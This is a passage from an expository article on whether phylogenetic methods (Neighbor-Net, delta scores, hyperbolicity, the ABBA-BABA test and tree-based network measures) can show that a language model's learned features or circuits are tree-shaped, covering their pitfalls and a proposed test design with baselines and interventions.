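If the distances fit a tree exactly, Neighbor-Net returns that tree. *Consistency of the Neighbor-Net Algorithm* (Bryant, Moulton and Spillner, 2007) proves this and, more generally, that the network reproduces the distances exactly whenever some set of splits around a circle can do so. Levy and Pachter relate the method to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of places. In the quartet, the trip A–B–C–D–A has length 12, while the other two possible trips have lengths 13 and 15.

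Real distances contain errors, and Neighbor-Net has many weights with which to fit them. For *n* items, it can use *n*(*n* − 1)/2 splits, each with its own weight, which is also the number of distances. With 100 items, that is 4,950 weights, whereas a tree has at most 197 branches. Many weights end up at zero, but noise can still produce small boxes in the network. Bryant and Huson (2023), in *NeighborNet*, add that calculating the weights can magnify small errors in the distances.

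In *Application of Phylogenetic Networks in Evolutionary Studies*, Huson and Bryant (2006) therefore propose testing whether the conflict is significant. The test uses bootstrapping to find a range of plausible weights for each split. If some tree has branch lengths within these ranges, and the range of every split missing from the tree includes zero, the data do not rule out a tree.

Neighbor-Net can also miss real conflicts, because it arranges the features around a circle and can only show splits that a straight cut across the circle could make. Suppose eight features cover every combination of red or blue, triangle or square, and large or small. Three straight cuts divide the edge of the circle into at most six stretches, and features in the same stretch are on the same side of every cut. Separating all eight combinations would take eight stretches, so no circular order can show the splits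 by color, shape, and size together.

Simulations of complicated histories show the same weakness. In *Quartet-based methods to reconstruct phylogenetic networks*, Neighbor-Net missed one split in a history with three reticulations in more than 90 of 100 runs. *QS-Net* reports that, with five reticulations, Neighbor-Net missed two splits in every run and three others in more than 90. It also added some false splits. Both papers present rival methods, but the limitation follows from the circle itself. The review *Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity* (2026) cautions that real data need not fit a circle and that forcing them to do so may distort calculations based on the network.

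### Why a box is not an event

The corners of a box in a split network usually do not represent ancestors, although the box may look like two lineages separating and joining again. The same set of splits can have several drawings. Huson and Bryant call split networks implicit, because they summarize conflicting signals, and contrast them with explicit networks, in which a node with two parents represents an event such as hybridization.

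Conflicts can also come from parallel evolution, too little data or a wrong model of how sequences change. If a network differs significantly from a tree, Huson and Bryant advise biologists to suspect the model first and try to improve it. Bryant and Huson compare a split network to a scatter plot, which can reveal outliers and odd patterns before anyone fits a model.

Bryant and Moulton used a split network to pick out a small group from 110 *Salmonella* gene sequences, then tested that group for recombination with another method. That method slides a window along the DNA and checks whether the stretch inside fits a significantly different tree from the sequence as a whole.

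### Features as the items

In a split network of a model's features, each split would divide the features into two groups. A box would mean that the distances between features support two splits that cross, such as one by colour and one by shape.

*Fast-nnt* (Newell and McMaster, 2026) describes an existing program that accepts any symmetric table of distances and handles 3,333 items in about 148 seconds. The Gemma graph by Shen and colleagues has 30,718 active features. These have about 472 million pairwise distances, so a researcher would probably choose a smaller group of related features. A drawing with thousands of items would also be hard to read.

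How well the network fits is harder to judge for features than for DNA. Bryant and Huson use

fit = 1 − Σ(d − p)² / Σd²

where *d* is an original distance and *p* is the corresponding distance in the network. They usually see values above 90% for biological sequences and warn that straight-line distances tend to fit poorly. For unrelated features, the opposite problem can occur. If the angles between them are typically about 5° above or below 90°, a star tree that places every pair exactly 90° apart has a fit of about 99.7%, although it groups nothing. A researcher should therefore compare the fit with that of a star tree.

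The bootstrap, in which biologists resample positions in the DNA, would also need a counterpart. For distances based on co-activation, researchers could resample texts and recalculate how often features are active together. Distances based on angles depend on the trained autoencoder, so researchers would have to train several autoencoders on different samples and match up their features.

The closest existing work clusters languages. *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Rama and colleagues ran translations of the same concepts through multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages. For each pair of languages, they averaged the distances between the resulting vectors, then used these averages to cluster the languages. The clusters matched known language families well, but this evidence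 about languages doesn't show how the model's features depend on one another.

### The ABBA-BABA test

Biologists who suspect that species interbred can test for it more directly. Hibbins and Hahn (2021), in *Phylogenomic approaches to detecting and characterizing introgression*, call the ABBA-BABA test the most widely used method for detecting introgression, the transfer of DNA between species through interbreeding. It requires DNA from three related species and an outgroup, a more distant relative that branched off earlier. The test is based on an assumed tree in which species 1 and 2 are each other's closest relatives.

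At each position where the DNA varies, A stands for the outgroup's version, which biologists assume is the ancestral one, and B stands for the newer version. Three patterns matter:

| Pattern | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 | Outgroup | Who shares the newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBAA | B | B | A | A | 1 and 2, as in the tree |
| ABBA | A | B | B | A | 2 and 3 |
| BABA | B | A | B | A | 1 and 3 |

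ABBA and BABA sites conflict with the tree, but they occur even without interbreeding. An ancestral population can carry several versions of a gene, and these may persist until after the next species has split off. Chance then determines which species inherit which version. This is called incomplete lineage sorting. Each of the two conflicting gene histories has a probability of

e^(−τ) / 3

where τ is the time between the two species splits, in units that depend on population size. If τ is 1, each conflicting history occurs in about 12% of genes, and the remaining 75% or so agree with the species tree. Chance favours neither species 1 nor species 2, so ABBA and BABA should be equally common. If species 2 and 3 interbred, ABBA becomes more common. The test statistic is

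D = (ABBA − BABA) / (ABBA + BABA)

With 60 ABBA sites and 40 BABA sites, D = 20/100 = 0.2. That isn't strong evidence, since 100 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. With 600 and 400 sites, D is still 0.2, but a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance if the sites were independent. But species inherit neighbouring sites together, so biologists divide the genome into large blocks and measure how much D changes when they leave out one block at a time.

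The same counts also determine a delta score. If the distance between two species is simply the number of sites at which they differ, and BBAA is the most common pattern and BABA the least, then

delta = (ABBA − BABA) / (BBAA − BABA)

With 200 BBAA sites, the example gives 20/160 = 0.125. Both scores measure the same imbalance, but the ABBA-BABA test also includes a prediction for the case without interbreeding, so biologists can check whether the imbalance is too large to be due to chance.

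The test can't detect interbreeding between species 1 and 2, because such interbreeding doesn't favour either conflicting pattern. An imbalance can also arise without any later interbreeding if the ancestral population was divided into partly separate groups.

### False positives from unequal rates

The test also assumes that each shared mutation arose only once. If the same mutation occurs independently in two species, they look related at that site. These coincidences cancel out when species 1 and 2 mutate at the same rate, but not when one mutates faster.

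Koppetsch, Malinsky and Matschiner (2024), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Introgression in the Presence of Among-Species Rate Variation*, measured this effect by simulating genomes of 20 million DNA letters. They multiplied the mutation rate of species 2 by factors between 0.25 and 4. In their main setting with equal rates and no interbreeding, D stayed below 0.015 and was never significant. With unequal rates and no interbreeding, D ranged from 0.05 to 0.21 and was significant in every data set. Weak interbreeding produced values of 0.04 to 0.31 in the main setting with equal rates, so the size of D did not distinguish interbreeding from unequal rates.

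The error could even suggest interbreeding between an unexpected pair of species. When species 2 mutated four times as fast, species 1 and 3 shared a version that species 2 lacked at about 43,000 sites, while species 2 and 3 shared a version that species 1 lacked at about 29,000. This gives a D of about 0.19, which suggested interbreeding between species 3 and species 1, the one with the normal rate. Species 2 shared more coincidental mutations with species 3 than species 1 did, but it shared even more with the outgroup, which had a longer branch. Where species 2 matched the outgroup in this way, species 1 and 3 were left with the same version. Species 2 also lost many older mutations that species 1 and 3 kept.

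Koppetsch and colleagues propose checking whether ABBA sites are clustered in the genome. Interbreeding passes on whole stretches of DNA, so the ABBA sites it creates occur in clusters, whereas those created by independent mutations are mostly scattered. Parts of the genome that mutate often can also create clusters, so one version of the check compares ABBA sites only with BABA sites.

### What the test would need from features

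To run the same calculation on features, a researcher could choose four features and record which are active on each input. Some parts of the biological test have an obvious counterpart and others have none:

| Biological test | Features |
|---|---|
| Species | Feature |
| Position in the DNA | Input, such as a word fragment |
| Newer version, B | The feature is active |
| Outgroup | None that researchers agree on |
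| Mutation along the branches of a tree | None |
| Large blocks of the genome | Perhaps whole documents |

An outgroup shows which version is ancestral because it shares an ancestor with the other species. An unrelated feature can't show this, and being inactive on a text is not an ancestral state. Nearby word fragments are also not independent, since they share a topic. Leaving out whole documents at a time would help with this dependence, but it would not give a reason to expect ABBA and BABA to be equally common.

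Without such a reason, D can be large even for unrelated features. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 are independently active on 1%, 4% and 10% of a million inputs, and the outgroup feature is never active. Features 2 and 3 are active without feature 1 on 3,960 inputs, and features 1 and 3 without feature 2 on 960. D is then 3,000/4,920, or about 0.61, only because feature 2 is active more often than feature 1. This is a more extreme form of the problem of unequal rates, since features can differ greatly in how often they are active.

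A usable test would need a model of what tree-like features look like. *Phylogenetic latent space models for network data* (2025) offers a possible starting point, although it models nodes in data such as social networks, not features of a language model. In its model, a number drifts at random along the branches of a tree, and at each fork it splits into copies that drift independently. Two leaves that share three quarters of their path from the root then have a correlation of 0.75. A researcher could simulate feature directions this way and compare their delta scores or boxes with those of real features. But nothing suggests that training makes features drift apart along a tree, so a mismatch might only mean that the drift model is wrong.

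### Trees with extra links

Another biological tool needs only a network with one-way links, not distances or an outgroup. Francis and Steel (2015), in *Which Phylogenetic Networks are Merely Trees with Additional Arcs?*, call a network tree-based if one can build it by drawing a rooted tree and adding links between points on its branches without creating a directed loop. To check this, one looks for a way to keep only one incoming link at every node with several parents, so that what remains is a tree that contains every node and has no new dead ends.

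A circuit graph is a network of this type, so the definition applies directly. In biology the arrows run from one ancestor to many species, whereas in a circuit they usually run from many inputs to one output. Reversing the circuit's arrows makes the output the root and the inputs the leaves, as in a computation tree. A result that several steps use then has several parents.

In the loan network, the basic check *p* has the parents *f* and *g*. Deleting the link between *g* and *p* leaves *g* with the guarantor input *x*₄, so the deletion creates no new dead end and the network is tree-based. Deleting the link between *f* and *p* works too. The network has two possible underlying trees, one with the basic check under *f* and one with it under *g*. Francis and Steel give a three-species network in which any of the three possible trees could be the underlying one.

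The four-node diamond, in which A feeds B and C and both feed D, is not tree-based. With the arrows reversed, B and C each lead only to A, so deleting either link to A leaves B or C as a dead end. The same happens in a neural network when two units have the same feature as their only input, for example when one responds to its positive values and the other to its negative values. The diamond and the loan network each have one extra link by the earlier count, but tree-basedness distinguishes them.

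Computers can quickly check whether a directed network is tree-based. For undirected networks, *How tree-based is my network?* (Fischer and Francis, 2019) describes this problem as NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Circuit graphs are directed, so they avoid this difficulty.

### How far a circuit is from tree-based

*New Characterisations of Tree-Based Networks and Proximity Measures* (2016) measures how far a network is from being tree-based by the smallest number of leaves one would have to add to make it so. This equals the smallest number of non-overlapping paths that cover all the nodes, minus the number of existing leaves. Counting inputs as leaves, the loan network needs four paths and has four leaves, so it scores 0, while the diamond needs two paths and has one leaf, so it scores 1. *Tree-based networks* (2017) extends the measure to networks whose nodes can have any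 number of links, which is necessary for circuit graphs.

In biology, an added leaf could be an extinct species or one that nobody sampled. In a circuit, it could be an input that researchers removed, as when Lindsey and colleagues deleted weak nodes and links from their attribution graphs. If B in the diamond also had a weak input of its own, the full graph would be tree-based, but the pruned one would not.

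A very dense network can also score 0. The fully connected network from earlier, with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, has 19,800 more links than a tree. But 100 paths, each passing through one unit in each layer, cover all its nodes, so it scores 0. With 10 inputs, it would score 90. For fully connected layers, the measure mostly compares the width of the layers with the number of inputs. It makes more sense to apply the measure to the links that interventions have shown to matter, and to also report how many more links the network has than a tree.

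In October 2026, Frohn and Suzuki, in *The nearest neighbor interchange proximity measure*, introduced a measure that counts how many small rearrangements would make a network tree-based. Each one swaps connections around a single link. For networks in which no node has more than three links, they proved that

added leaves ≤ rearrangements ≤ missing nodes

The missing nodes are those left out of the largest tree that fits inside the network and has the same root and leaves. Frohn and Suzuki describe networks that need only one rearrangement, although the number of missing nodes can be arbitrarily large.

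For a circuit, the number of missing nodes has the clearest meaning. It is the smallest number of steps that a tree-shaped explanation must leave out if it includes every input, follows the circuit's links and repeats nothing. A rearrangement changes which parts feed which, so it describes a different computation. A tree with no missing nodes can still misrepresent the computation, as the loan network did without its link from *p* to *g*.

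## What the tests can and cannot show about a network

We cannot safely infer from tree-like distances that a network's computation is tree-shaped, nor can we infer reuse or merging from conflicting distances. Both inferences are unsafe even in biology, where the distances do arise from the history that biologists want to reconstruct.

### Tree-like distances without a tree

In *Tree-Like Reticulation Networks*, Francis and Steel (2014) asked whether a history with hybrid species can produce distances that fit a tree exactly. In their model, each of a hybrid's genes comes from one of its two parents. Picking one parent for every hybrid leaves an ordinary tree, which biologists call a displayed tree. The distance between two species is their average distance across the displayed trees, weighted by the share of genes that follow each tree.

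The quartet tree from the earlier examples has A and B at one end of a middle branch of length 2, C and D at the other end, and outer branches of length 1. Suppose that A is really a hybrid. B's lineage and the lineage leading to C and D separate at the root, and each changes by 0.5. They then hybridize to produce A's lineage, which takes half its genes from each. The network displays two trees:

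| Branch | A's genes come from B's lineage | A's genes come from the C and D lineage | Average | Original tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| To B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| To C, to D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averages equal the original branch lengths, so all six distances are unchanged and the delta score is 0. No analysis of these distances could reveal that A has two parents.

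Francis and Steel proved two general statements:

- If distances exactly fit a tree in which every fork is two-way, they also fit a network with one hybridization next to the root.
- No other hybridization network gives distances that fit a tree, whether it has one hybridization elsewhere or several anywhere.

They count 4(*n* − 3) networks of the permitted kind for each tree with *n* species. The construction in their proof gives 3(*n* − 2), because the hybridization can be at any of the tree's *n* − 2 forks and any of the three subtrees there can be the hybrid. For four species, this gives six networks instead of four. In the two additional networks, the hybrid is the ancestor of A and B, or of C and D.

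The position of the hybridization matters because distances don't depend on where the root is. Both displayed trees in the example group A with B and C with D once the root is ignored, and differ only in branch lengths. Averaging trees with the same grouping always gives a tree with that grouping.

Averaging two different groupings never gives a tree. If some genes group A with B and the rest group B with C, then AC + BD is one of the two largest sums in both trees. Each of the other sums is smaller in one of the trees, so AC + BD is strictly the largest on average and the four-point condition fails. The earlier 75:25 mixture, with sums of 5, 7 and 8, is an example.

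With three groupings, the conflicts can cancel. Suppose 60% of genes follow the original tree, 20% follow a tree of the same size that groups B with C, and 20% follow one that groups A with C. The sums are 5.6, 7.2 and 7.2, so the delta score is 0 although 40% of the genes conflict with the tree. Hybridization alone can't produce this balance in this model, but gene transfer can, because one species can receive genes from several others. Francis and Steel give an example with two transfers in which the distances can fit a different tree from the one that remains when the transfers are removed.

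*Tree-Metrizable HGT Networks* (Hendriksen and Francis, 2019) extends this to any number of species. It describes networks with *n* species and *n* − 2 transfers that can fit *n* − 1 different trees, depending on the branch lengths and the shares of genes. With six species, for example, four transfers can produce distances that exactly fit any of five trees. A perfect fit requires an exact balance, but an approximate balance is enough for a low delta score.

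In *Identifiability of local and global features of phylogenetic networks from average distances*, Xu and Ané (2021) explain the exceptions more generally. A part of a network that connects to the rest at only two or three places can shrink to a single point without changing any average distance, however many loops it contains, provided that the surrounding branch lengths change to compensate. The four-node diamond is such a part if only its top and bottom nodes have other links. Average distances are enough to detect a loop with four connections, but not to identify which of its corners is the hybrid.

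### Why the theorem is only a warning

The theorem by Francis and Steel is not a result about neural networks, whose features break most of its assumptions:

- Species sit at the tips of the network, and their distances add up the genetic change along the paths between them. Features occur at every stage of a computation, and angles or co-activation rates don't add up along its links.
- Each gene comes from one parent. In the loan network, the basic check *p* uses both of its inputs on every run, so there are no displayed trees to average.
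- A hybrid has exactly two parents, which lived at the same time. A feature can have any number of parents, and the residual stream allows them to be in layers far apart.
- All species descend from one root, whereas a circuit usually starts from many inputs.

Theorems of this kind show what ideal data could reveal, but *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks* (2026) points out that they don't address how methods behave when the assumptions are false. The reassuring half of the theorem therefore doesn't apply to features, so a delta score of 0 doesn't limit a circuit to one joining near the root. In the loan network, every quartet of parts scored 0 when the distances came from switching parts off, even though *p* feeds two later steps.

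Measuring distances along the circuit's own links can also mislead, as the earlier chain of ten diamonds shows. A single diamond has a maximum hyperbolicity of 1 and a diameter of 2, so its relative hyperbolicity is 0.5, the highest possible value. The chain's maximum hyperbolicity is still 1, but its diameter is 20, so its relative hyperbolicity is only 0.05. By this measure the chain is far more tree-like than one diamond, although writing it out as a tree takes 4,093 nodes.

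Chen, Hu and colleagues (2012), in *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs*, proved a similar result for ringed trees, which are binary trees with an added ring of links around each level. A ringed tree with 2,047 nodes has about 2,000 more links than an ordinary tree, but the hyperbolicity of ringed trees stays below a fixed limit however large they are. Adding random links between distant leaves can remove that limit, while links that rarely reach far around the ring have much less effect. Hyperbolicity therefore depends more on the length of the loops than on their number. In a neural network, even a very short loop can contain a reused feature, so low hyperbolicity does not rule out reuse.

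### Conflict without joining

Inferring joining from conflict also fails, but for different reasons. In biology, incomplete lineage sorting produces two conflicting histories that cancel when averaged over very many genes, but not in a small sample. Among 100 genes, they might occur 15 and 9 times instead of about 12 times each. If each gene has one informative site, the delta score is then 6/67, or about 0.09, without any interbreeding. Conflict from coincidental mutations need not cancel even in a large sample.

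Measurement error makes it hard to separate these causes. *A Unified Framework for Trees, Multi-Dimensional Scaling and Planar Graphs* (2010) describes a check on a Neighbor-Net diagram of genetic distances between human populations. The check added resampled errors to the distances, rebuilt the diagram 1,000 times, and counted how often each split returned. Most internal splits had weak support, and no part of the diagram consistently contradicted a tree. In *The problems with distance-based phylogenetic relationships* (2016), David Bryant, one of Neighbor-Net's developers, argues that a loss of information, both in distances and in character data such as aligned DNA sequences, has also frustrated the best efforts to build effective recombination tests on Neighbor-Net.

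Learned features have no established equivalents of these processes, but at least three things could create conflict among them without any reuse or merging.

Superposition can make the distances between features conflict with a tree even when the features are unrelated. Suppose a small network stores five unrelated features in two dimensions, at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart and the others 144° apart. For any four of the features, the three sums of paired distances are 144°, 216° and 288°, which gives a delta score of 0.5 and a relative hyperbolicity of 0.25. This conflict is large, but it comes entirely from fitting five features into two dimensions.

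The dictionary can also make a result misleading. Even if the model keeps colour and shape apart and never combines them, a sparse autoencoder may learn a "red triangle" feature, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, as in the "Lily" example. The features for red and blue triangles and squares had a delta score of 1, which seemed to show that each had two parents. In this case, the angles would correctly show that colour and shape cross, but the two would be combined only in the dictionary.

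Features can also occur together only because the data pair them. For example, a dataset might contain 400 texts, 100 each about a court in Paris, a court in Chicago, a hospital in Paris and a hospital in Chicago. The features "court", "hospital", "Paris" and "Chicago" are each active on 200 texts. A place and an institution have a Jaccard distance of 2/3, while the two places are at distance 1, as are the two institutions. The sums are 4/3, 4/3 and 2, so the delta score is 1. The score would be the same even if the network detected each word separately and never combined them.

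### Random vectors score high and low at once

Two standard measures can give opposite impressions even without errors or misleading data. The following calculation with random vectors is a simple example. It is not from a published source, but it relies only on basic facts about the normal distribution.

Take vectors with *d* = 1,000 coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between two of them is

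|xᵢ − xⱼ|² = |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ

Its average is 2*d* = 2,000, so a typical distance is √2,000, or about 44.7. The squared distance seldom departs far from its average, and a small departure changes the distance by that amount divided by 2 × 44.7. This gives

dᵢⱼ ≈ constant + (|xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|²) / (2√(2d)) − xᵢ·xⱼ / √(2d)

Each of a quartet's three sums contains the squared length of every vector exactly once. The lengths therefore cancel when we compare the sums, and only the products differ. For the sum that pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the remaining part is

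−(x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄) / √(2d)

Each product has mean 0 and variance *d*, so this expression has variance 2*d*/(2*d*) = 1. The three sums use different pairs, so they vary almost like three independent draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the largest of three such draws exceeds the middle one by about 0.85, and the middle one exceeds the smallest by the same amount.

The delta score divides the upper gap by the sum of both gaps. Neither gap tends to be larger, so the score averages 0.5. Hyperbolicity is half the upper gap. It averages about 0.42, which is only 0.0095 of a typical distance and about 0.009 of the slightly larger diameter.

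| Dimensions | Typical distance | Mean delta score | Mean hyperbolicity / typical distance | Mean Q-residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 0.5 | 0.0095 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 141.4 | 0.5 | 0.0030 | 0.00006 |

In 1,000 dimensions, the random vectors have a lower Q-residual than the Indo-European vocabulary (0.002), which would make them more tree-like than those languages. But their delta score is higher than that of any of the languages or canoes in the earlier comparisons, which would make them the least tree-like.

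Both results are correct. The vectors almost fit a star tree in which every branch is 22.4 long. In that tree, the distance between any two vectors is 44.7, and the actual distances typically differ from this by only about 1, or 2%. Hyperbolicity is low because the tree fits so well. The delta score is 0.5 because the tree has no groups within it, and the small remaining errors don't fit any one grouping better than another.

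Gilbert and Yim (2024) examined the same problem mathematically in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*. For points from a high-dimensional normal distribution, the average hyperbolicity becomes negligible compared with the distances between them, although ordinary space is not tree-like. They also studied slimness, which measures how far a point on one side of a triangle can be from the other two sides and is 0 for every triangle in a tree. They proved that low average slimness implies low average hyperbolicity, but not the reverse.

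Measured by slimness, the random vectors are clearly not tree-like. Any three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle, and the middle of one side is about 0.43 side lengths from the nearest other side. With sides of 44.7, that distance is about 19, compared with an average hyperbolicity of 0.42. But measuring slimness requires paths between the items as well as distances, and it isn't clear what a straight line between two learned features would represent.

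### How published values compare

A hyperbolicity value is hard to interpret without comparable values from data whose structure is known. Chakerian and Holmes (2010) provide some in *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees*. They simulated about 500 points at a time and divided the largest gap between the top two sums by the diameter, without halving the gap. Random points in 25 dimensions scored 0.41 to 0.51, depending on the distribution and the type of distance, while sequences that evolved along a tree scored 0.07 to 0.08. They also applied the measure to the distances between 250 whole trees, each estimated from resampled DNA, and got 0.47. They concluded that an ordinary map would represent these distances well.

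The reported figures use the largest gap, so comparing them with an average would be seriously misleading. For normally distributed points in 25 dimensions, the mean gap is about 0.85 and the diameter in the simulations was 11.66. Dividing the mean gap by the diameter gives 0.07, about the same as the ratio based on the largest gap for data that came from a tree.

Some published claims about tree-likeness lack a comparison with random data. Qiao and colleagues measured distances between 32 language models and found a mean hyperbolicity of 0.015 of the diameter, with a maximum of 0.125. They interpreted this as approximate tree structure with local departures. But random vectors in 1,000 dimensions have a mean of about 0.01, so 0.015 alone is no evidence of a tree. A fair baseline would also need an outlier as remote as GPT-2, because such an outlier increases the diameter. The fact that 21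 of the 32 models have a nearest neighbour from their own family is better evidence that the models form groups.

*Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports an average relative hyperbolicity of about 0.3 for text vectors and calls their organization tree-like. On the doubled scale that Khrulkov and colleagues used, which matches the scale in Chakerian and Holmes's simulations, 0.3 is closer to the scores of random points than to those of sequences from a tree. Without the doubling, 0.3 would be about the highest value that straight-line distances allow. Since scores for random points also depend on the number of dimensions, a firm conclusion would require comparing the text vectors with random points that match them.

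Reporting both the delta score and hyperbolicity avoids some of these errors. The examples so far fall into distinct combinations:

| Items | Delta score | Hyperbolicity / diameter | Actual structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for two dog and two cat breeds | 0 | 0 | Two groups |
| Random vectors in 1,000 dimensions | 0.5 on average | about 0.01 on average | No groups |
| Five unrelated features in two dimensions | 0.5 | 0.25 | No groups, but strong interference |
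| Red and blue triangles and squares | 1 | 0.33 | Two groupings that cross |

If both scores are high, the conflict is substantial, but the pentagon shows that it need not come from features with two parents.

### Designing a sound test

A test of learned features should begin with a precise claim, such as "these 40 features form a taxonomy in which each has one parent". Researchers should choose the features by a stated rule and fix the distance before calculating any scores, because someone who tried several combinations of features and distance could probably find one that looked tree-like. The choice of distance can decide the result, as it did for the four colour-and-shape features.

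The scores then need baselines. Three kinds would answer different questions:

- **Shuffled data** show what the features would score if they were unrelated. For co-activation, researchers can move each feature's activations to randomly chosen documents, which preserves how often it is active. Shuffling texts doesn't change angles, so for those they need random directions with the same overall spread as the real ones.
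- **An untrained network** shows what the architecture and the autoencoder produce by themselves. It should have the same design as the trained network, and researchers should train the same kind of autoencoder on its activations.
- **Planted trees and diamonds** show whether the test can find structure that is really there. Researchers would create artificial features with one parent or two, add realistic noise and interference, and put them through the whole procedure. If the test misses half of the planted diamonds, its failure to find any among the real features is weak evidence.

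Forty features have 91,390 quartets but only 780 distances, so the quartets are far from being 91,390 independent pieces of evidence. Researchers can account for this by comparing the average score for the real data with the average score for each of, say, 999 shuffled sets. If the real score is the lowest, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000.

That would show only that the features have more tree-like distances than unrelated ones do. Testing the claim about single parents also requires the comparison with planted diamonds and a measurement of how much better the best-fitting tree fits than a star tree. Chakerian and Holmes suggest re-estimating the tree many times from resampled data and checking whether the star tree lies within the resulting cloud of trees. If it does, the data are probably not tree-like. For features, researchers could resample the texts or train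 several autoencoders from different random starts.

### Confirming a joining

Researchers can use distances to decide where to look for reuse and merging, but they have to confirm each case with interventions. Suppose the scores suggest that "red triangle" has the parents "red" and "triangle". If both parents are present in an earlier layer, a researcher can remove each separately, then both together, and measure the effect on later steps.

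The pattern of effects from removing inputs helps distinguish a real combination from an artifact of the dictionary. The basic check *p* in the loan network falls from 1 to 0 if either input is removed, and removing both has no further effect. If the model instead represents "red" and "triangle" separately, and later steps add their effects, removing one takes away only its own contribution. The researcher should measure this in the model's later layers or its output, not in the strength of the "red triangle" feature, because the autoencoder's encoder may have a threshold of its own that could make two separate directions look like an AND.

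Showing reuse, where *p* feeds both *f* and *g*, requires a different intervention. A researcher would use path patching to change only what *p* sends to *f*, and then only what it sends to *g*. Each change should alter only the intended feature, and both changes should affect the output on the same input. As a control, the researcher could repeat this with unrelated features that are active about equally often.

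One well-confirmed case of an intermediate result with a second use is enough to refute the claim that each intermediate result in that computation has only one. A tree-shaped description may still be useful, because the second use may have little effect, so a report of the case should include the size of that effect. For a taxonomy, the evidence against a tree would be much more conflict than in planted trees with the same noise, and about as much as in planted diamonds. The same conflicts should also appear in independently trained autoencoders.

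No distance score can establish that a computation is tree-shaped. Interventions can only put an upper bound on how common exceptions are. If researchers test a random sample of 100 possible joinings and confirm none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all possible joinings are real, provided their interventions would have detected any real ones. This bound applies only to the features in the dictionary and the kinds of input tested.

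### What researchers have already done

Most parts of this design exist in some form, but no published study appears to have combined them to test learned features.

| Step | Closest published work | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measure tree-likeness from distances | Khrulkov and colleagues for images, Yang and colleagues for word fragments, Qiao and colleagues for whole models | Scores for learned features |
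| Compare with random structure | Shen and colleagues used random and deliberately wrong parents to set a threshold | Delta scores for shuffled features |
| Compare with an untrained network | Yang and colleagues for hyperbolicity, Sutter and colleagues for interventions | Delta scores for features from an untrained network |
| Plant a known structure | Shen and colleagues used 24 artificial features with up to two parents | Delta scores or split networks for such features |
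| Intervene on links or features | Merullo and colleagues for attention heads, Lindsey and colleagues for groups of features | Interventions on joinings that distances suggested |

Yang and colleagues state that a low score does not identify a causal circuit or prove that a model stores a tree. Anyone who wanted to use their published values as a baseline would first have to resolve the problem with them.

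The artificial data would be an easy place to start, because the parents are known. Even there, the choice of distance would matter. The 24 features had 24 dimensions, so their directions may all have been at right angles to each other. If so, these equal angles would fit a star tree, and the delta score would be 0 whether each child had one parent or two. A distance based on co-activation might distinguish the two cases, because a child could be active only when all its parents were. If it did, researchers could pack the same features into fewer dimensions to find out how much superposition makes the test fail.
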